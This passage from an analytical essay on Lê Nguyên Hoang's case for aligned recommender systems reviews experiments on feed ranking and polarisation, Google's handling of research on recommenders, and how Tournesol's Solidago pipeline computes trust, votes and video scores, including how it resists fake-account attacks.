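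Experiments on real platforms have lasted longer. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and in other tests removed reshared posts or showed less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts up or down the feed on X, formerly Twitter, and got a different result. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes for ten days felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more of them felt colder. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also found, in a controlled experiment, that personalisation combined with a reward for engagement made audiences more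 polarised.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of alternative rankings, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from 95 reputable sources.

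Together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees; in recent decades it has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the reduction in hostility only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so it deserves some caution. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would adapt to it and it would also apply on phones.

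*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation so far for the null results at Meta. In 2023 the researchers assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. They report that people who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who moved to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. Neither move affected hostility between parties.

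This asymmetry suggests that turning an algorithm off may not reveal the influence it has already had. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow on the chronological feed. According to Scimex's summary of the study of 4,965 users, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the effects persist after people switch back. The inference is reasonable, but it rests largely on people who had chosen the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

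These studies weaken the claim that recommenders are a major cause of radicalisation or partisan hatred, but they also show that ranking can change political views. They leave much of Hoang's case untested. None followed people for years, and none measured what happens when fake accounts attack a recommender. Hoang also expects much of the harm to come from how creators and politicians adapt to recommenders, and an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds does not change their incentives.

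The study by Stray and colleagues comes closest to testing mute news. Its five rankings had no overall effect on what people knew about current events, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to inform the public by changing feeds. But only one of the five was designed to add news, so the combined result is a weak test. Stray and colleagues also cite growing evidence that most users rarely encounter misleading content, which gives Hoang some support for worrying less about fake news and more about what people never see.

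### From a cause area to a threat to democracy

Hoang addressed the 2020 post to people choosing where to do the most good, and mostly described what aligned recommenders could achieve. *La dictature des algorithmes* (2024), by Hoang and Fourquet, is written for the general public and presents recommenders as a political problem. The publisher describes them as dangerous for humanity and controlled by multinationals and authoritarian states. According to the book's subtitle, a democratic digital transition is possible. Fourquet is a former engineer who spent three years as a columnist on the attention economy, according to *Le book des ouvrages*, a book catalogue from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research. By 2024, Hoang was president of the association behind Tournesol, the remedy he proposes.

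The shift makes the case depend less on calculations of lives saved. Someone can object to a few companies controlling what billions of people see even if the effect on each person is small, much as people object to one owner buying every newspaper in a country. But the description also lists political polarisation and worse mental health among consequences that are "now well identified". For polarisation, the experiments don't justify that much confidence.

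A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, by another writer with comments and contributions from Hoang, returned to the comparison with AGI. It calls recommenders an amplifier of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) because bad recommendations might misinform politicians, who might then make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. As an example of mute news, it says a major climate report got no visibility because it came out at the same time as the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris. That is an exaggeration, since the report made front pages around the world.

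The essay claims much less than Hoang did in 2020. It recommends work on recommenders as viable for people who think AGI is more than ten years away, because reforms would then have time to change society. The heads of several leading AI companies expect AGI sooner. The essay replies that even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% should care about the other 80% of possible futures. This is a good argument for doing some work on recommenders, but it doesn't show that they are the most urgent AI risk.

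### Whether companies will cooperate

Any plan to align the big recommenders needs the cooperation of the companies that own them, or laws that compel it. It was a discouraging sign that the Goodhart paper was delayed at Google. El-Mhamdi and Hoang blame the delay on the paper's mention of YouTube, and Google does not seem to have responded publicly to their account.

It does fit a Reuters report about another paper, which Business Recorder ran as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics", including systems that recommend content. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommenders to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google products from a draft that had mentioned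 YouTube. Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was trying to improve its review process.

El Mhamdi left Google in February 2023. He told Bloomberg that the company refused to engage directly with ethical issues, in a story Insurance Journal ran as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had questioned his work under its name on a paper about the limits of large AI models, so he published it under his academic affiliation. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

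Hoang had already attacked Google in a video and a forum post, *Google's ethics is alarming*, after the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs there. Several readers thought the video was one-sided. They pointed out that Google said Gebru had offered to resign and Mitchell had shared company correspondence with outsiders.

A company that controls what its researchers publish may still improve its product. Facebook found that users were posting the most extreme content its rules allowed, because such posts spread widely, and it began to recommend them less. Hoang took such changes as a sign that pressure could work. Commercial cost may also be a smaller obstacle than he feared. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. However, users reported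 slightly worse experiences, which a company could cite as a reason to keep its current ranking.

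## How Tournesol turns judgments into recommendations

If YouTube stopped ranking videos by engagement, it would need something else to rank them by. In Hoang's roadmap, Charlie provides this, and needs data on what people want recommended once they have thought about it. Clicks don't supply that data, and fake accounts can corrupt them. In *Tournesol* (2021), Hoang and 15 colleagues argued that no learning algorithm could be safe without a large, secure collection of such judgements. They knew of none, and their platform, Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), is their attempt to build one.

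Tournesol began as a spare-time project. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said that it grew out of five years of discussions at EPFL, and that a few friends spent a year developing the site before founding a non-profit association in April 2021.

### The question contributors answer

A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. The team chose comparisons over marks out of five because they worried that people use such scales differently. If a mathematics video attracts very rigorous reviewers and a diet video attracts lenient ones, the mathematics video may get the lower mark for reliability even if it is more reliable. Some contributors might also give only top and bottom marks. Comparisons reduce these problems because a strict reviewer is strict about both videos.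 But they take more effort than marks, and the team accepts that this probably drives some people away.

The main criterion is "should be largely recommended", where "largely" means "widely". Contributors can also compare videos on nine optional criteria: reliable and not misleading, important and actionable, engaging and thought-provoking, encourages better habits, clear and pedagogical, layman-friendly, diversity and inclusion, resilience to backfiring risks, and entertaining and relaxing. The team expects most people to go by these names and ignore the longer definitions. But not many contributors would guess from the name that "resilience to backfiring risks" means a video is safe to show to all sorts of viewers because few will misunderstand it.

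The team wants the slider to capture people's volitions rather than the impulses behind their clicks. It does so imperfectly, because a volition concerns what a person wants for their own life, while Tournesol asks contributors what everyone should see. The 2022 paper *Tournesol* describes contributors as judging as if they were the recommendation algorithm. A person may sincerely wish to watch more opera without thinking that YouTube should promote opera to two billion people.

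Contributors can also answer the slider question on impulse. From the start, the platform recorded how long they took and how they moved the slider, so that researchers could later separate quick reactions from considered judgements. In 2024 the team still listed separating the two as future work.

### From email addresses to votes

Solidago, the software that turns contributors' answers into scores, first estimates how far to trust each account. It gives starting trust to people who confirm an email address at a domain where creating addresses in bulk is hard. The team maintains the list of these domains by hand. The list includes the World Health Organization and EPFL but not Gmail, so most of the public can't gain starting trust this way. Users can therefore also vouch that another account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the platform.

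Trust spreads through these vouches. If a user vouches for n people, each receives the user's trust multiplied by 0.8/(5 + n). The 5 keeps a new vouch from taking much away from earlier ones. A user with a trust of 1 passes 0.13 to a single person, or 0.11 each to two people. An account's trust is its starting trust plus whatever it receives, capped at 1.

This formula is a defence against Sybil attacks, in which one person gains influence by creating many fake accounts. Suppose a fully trusted user dishonestly vouches for 1,000 fakes. Each fake receives 0.8/1,005, so together they receive about 0.8. The fakes can then vouch for one another, but each round passes on at most 80% of the trust from the round before. Their total trust therefore can't exceed 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which is 4, however many fakes there are. In Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the software's documentation, verified accounts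 start with a trust of 0.8 rather than the paper's 1. This lowers the limit to 3.2 if nobody else has vouched for the attacker.

However, the limit applies to each dishonest account separately. Someone who took over a university's mail server could create hundreds of addresses with full starting trust, and vouching would multiply that trust. The team acknowledged this danger in 2021.

Solidago then assigns votes separately for each video. A contributor's vote normally equals their trust, but users of the platform asked for untrusted people to count too. Solidago therefore raises the smallest votes on a video to a common minimum, set so that the extra votes total at most 2 + 0.1T, where T is the total trust of everyone who rated the video. If T is 10, under-trusted accounts share at most 3 extra votes, however many accounts there are. Contributors who rate a video privately get half a vote,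 because outsiders cannot check private ratings. The private option exists for people who might face retaliation, for example if they promote a video that criticises their employer.

### From comparisons to personal scores

Solidago then calculates each contributor's own score for every video they have compared. It uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model, from the same family as chess ratings. Unlike chess ratings, which use only wins, draws and losses, the model also uses how far the contributor moved the slider, on a scale from −10 to 10.

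If a contributor's true scores for two videos differ by d, then in the model their slider position is partly random, with an average of 10(coth d − 1/d) towards the better video, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. The average position is 3.1 for a gap of 1, 6.7 for a gap of 3, and 9 for a gap of 10. Solidago uses this model to find the scores that best explain all of the contributor's comparisons, with a weak penalty for scores far from zero. If the contributor has made only one comparison and pushed the slider to the end, the preferred video gets 5 and the other gets −5. If they pushed it halfway from the centre to the end, the scores are about 0.9 and −0.9.

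The model comes with a proof that a contributor who shifts their comparisons in a video's favour cannot lower their own score for it. Other methods can break this rule because a video's score depends on many linked comparisons. Solidago also estimates how uncertain each score is, so that a contributor who has made few comparisons involving a video has less influence on its final score.

Personal scores from different people are not yet comparable. Someone who has compared only excellent videos will give some of them negative scores, and someone who often uses the ends of the slider will produce wide gaps between scores. Solidago forms a reference group of up to 100 of the most active contributors with a trust of at least 0.1, then adjusts everyone's scores using the videos they have in common. If one contributor puts a gap of 2 between two videos and the reference group puts a gap of 6, Solidago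 multiplies that contributor's scores by about 3. It then shifts them up or down to match. The method limits how much any single person can distort the scale, but the habits of the most active contributors still define it.

People also tend to compare videos they already think are good. Without a correction, an average video on Tournesol would score 0, the same as a video nobody has rated. The team therefore shifts the scale so that only 15% of rated videos score below 0. This assumes that 15% of rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. The team chose this figure because it spread the scores out well, and had not tested it on random videos.

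### One score for each video

Solidago combines these personal scores into a single score, m, set where opposing pulls balance. Contributors whose score for the video is above m pull it up, and those whose score is below m pull it down. The strength of each pull depends on the contributor's vote and hardly at all on how far their score is from m, so exaggerating gains them little, whereas one absurd score could move a simple average a long way. A further pull of strength m/0.1 draws m towards zero, which keeps videos with few votes from getting extreme scores.

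This gives the step Lipschitz resilience, a guarantee that a participant's effect on the result is at most a fixed multiple, here 0.1, of their voting weight. Solidago then converts m to a displayed score between −100 and 100 with the formula 100m/√(1 + m²). If everything else stays the same, one full vote can move a video from 0 to at most about 10 or −10. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20, which two people cannot reach because their limit is 19.6.

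With Tournesol's settings, a contributor below m pulls it down four times as hard as one above pulls it up. When there are many votes, m settles near the 20% quantile, with a fifth of the votes below it. Equal pulls would give the median. The team chose the lower quantile to favour videos that few people object to over videos that half the community loves and the other half hates. When they varied the quantile on 484 heavily compared videos, the ones that lost the most places were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat.

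The main text of *Solidago* swaps the two strengths by mistake, which would produce the 80% quantile and favour divisive videos. The appendix derivation gives the downward pull the larger weight, and the documentation confirms the 20% setting.

Because of the 20% quantile, approval counts for much less than the general guarantee implies. A full vote in favour of a video can add only about 2.5 points to a score of 0, while a full vote against can subtract 10. Even if nobody votes against it, a video needs nine full votes in favour, rather than three, to reach 20.

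It also changes what the attacker with 1,000 fake accounts can do. Suppose ten fully trusted people love a video, which gives it a score of up to 24, and the attacker and all the fake accounts rate it as terrible. Vouching gives the fake accounts a combined trust of about 3.9, and the rule for under-trusted users adds about 3.5 votes. The attacker's own vote brings the total to 8.4, against ten from the honest contributors. Because each of the 8.4 votes pulls four times as hard, they could drive the video's score down to about −50.

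Promoting a bad video is harder. If nobody else had rated it, the same accounts could lift it to about 18, just short of a recommendation, and honest objections would quickly pull it down. Two dishonest trusted users working together could get it past 20. Tournesol's settings thus protect viewers from bad recommendations better than they protect good videos from sabotage, which is a weakness in a project meant partly to keep important information from going unseen. The formulas alone would not stop such an attack, but contributors might notice it, since anyone can download the public comparisons.

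### Tests and use

The team tested Solidago on simulated communities of 30 users. Honest users roughly agreed about which videos were good, and dishonest users held exactly the opposite views. With the strictest limit on each user's influence, the final scores still partly matched the honest users' values when those users were a minority, which is evidently what the authors mean. When most users were honest, looser limits gave more accurate results, because the strict limit also reduces honest users' influence.

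These tests leave out the most effective attack, because the simulation never gave starting trust to a dishonest user. The simulation also combined scores with a median instead of the 20% quantile that Tournesol uses. The team says it has no security guarantee for the whole pipeline. The guarantee for each step assumes fixed inputs, but on the real platform one person's comparisons can affect how Solidago rescales other people's scores.

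Tournesol has run Solidago since September 2023. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Each video had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, but the distribution was very uneven. Only 484 videos in the public data, the ones used in the quantile test, had at least 100 comparisons from at least ten people. In *Tournesol (English)*, a forum run by users, one contributor reports making about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos. Nobody else had compared around half of those videos, so none of that half could be recommended under the present rules. By contrast, another video cited on the forum had 136 comparisons by 47 contributors and scored 37.

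More recent totals for the platform are hard to find, but user counts for its browser extension give a rough idea of its audience. The extension places Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's homepage, even for people without a Tournesol account. Its Firefox listing showed 1,707 users in May 2026, and Chromeboard's page *Tournesol Extension* listed more than 4,000 Chrome users early that year. When the team published the Solidago paper, it had not measured whether Tournesol changes what people watch, and it called for experiments to find out. Until someone runs them, Tournesol is evidence that volunteers can produce a working ranking, but not that the ranking benefits viewers.

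### Who decides what is good

The Tournesol team suspects that its contributors differ greatly from the wider public. That is likely for a project whose best-known founder is a French science YouTuber, and more comparisons from the same kind of people would not fix this. The team suggests predicting how people who don't take part would have voted, based on similar people who do. This would in effect give more weight to members of under-represented groups, which would give attackers a reason to pose as members. The team also suggests letting people delegate their vote to someone they trust, which could bring in people who don't have time to compare videos.

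The email rule gives an advantage to people at universities and large organisations, who are not representative of society either. Vouching and the minimum vote partly offset this, but the team would also like to record which contributors have relevant expertise, perhaps with help from Amnesty International or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Expert judgements would probably improve the reliability scores. They are harder to justify for the main criterion, because knowing whether a climate video is accurate is not enough to decide whether it deserves more attention than a video about malaria.

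In a 2024 article, Gibert, Hoang and Lambrecht argue that YouTube should devote a modest share of its recommendations, for example 2%, to the climate. They compare YouTube to a librarian, who has to display some books more prominently than others and is responsible for the choice. They also argue that YouTube has a duty of reparation, and that with 2 billion users even a small change could do a lot of good. In a popular version published by Stuff, *Online algorithm could help save the planet* (2025), they say this change could advance climate action across the political spectrum. If recommendations account for 50% to 70% of the billion hours people watch each day, 2% of them would come to 10 to 14 million hours a day, assuming people watched the climate videos for as long as the ones they replaced.

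The comparison with a librarian is a good answer to the idea that YouTube could stay neutral, but it doesn't show that the climate should come first, or who should decide. A government could use the same argument to demand 2% for patriotic videos. Gibert and colleagues consider versions of the scheme with different degrees of transparency and centralisation, and a public vote would be one way to avoid leaving the choice to a company or a ministry. But Tournesol's contributors might not choose the climate. The subject is divisive in many countries, and under the 20% quantile a determined minority can keep a video's score low even if most contributors want everyone to see it.

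Tournesol has no control over YouTube's ranking, but any company is free to reuse its public data, and the team hopes that developers will train recommenders, and perhaps language models, on them. If YouTube did so, a high Tournesol score would be worth a lot of money, and creators and propagandists would have far more reason to attack the platform. The team expects to adjust the limit on each vote as Tournesol becomes more important. A stricter limit would weaken every attack, but a good video would also need more honest contributors to be recommended.
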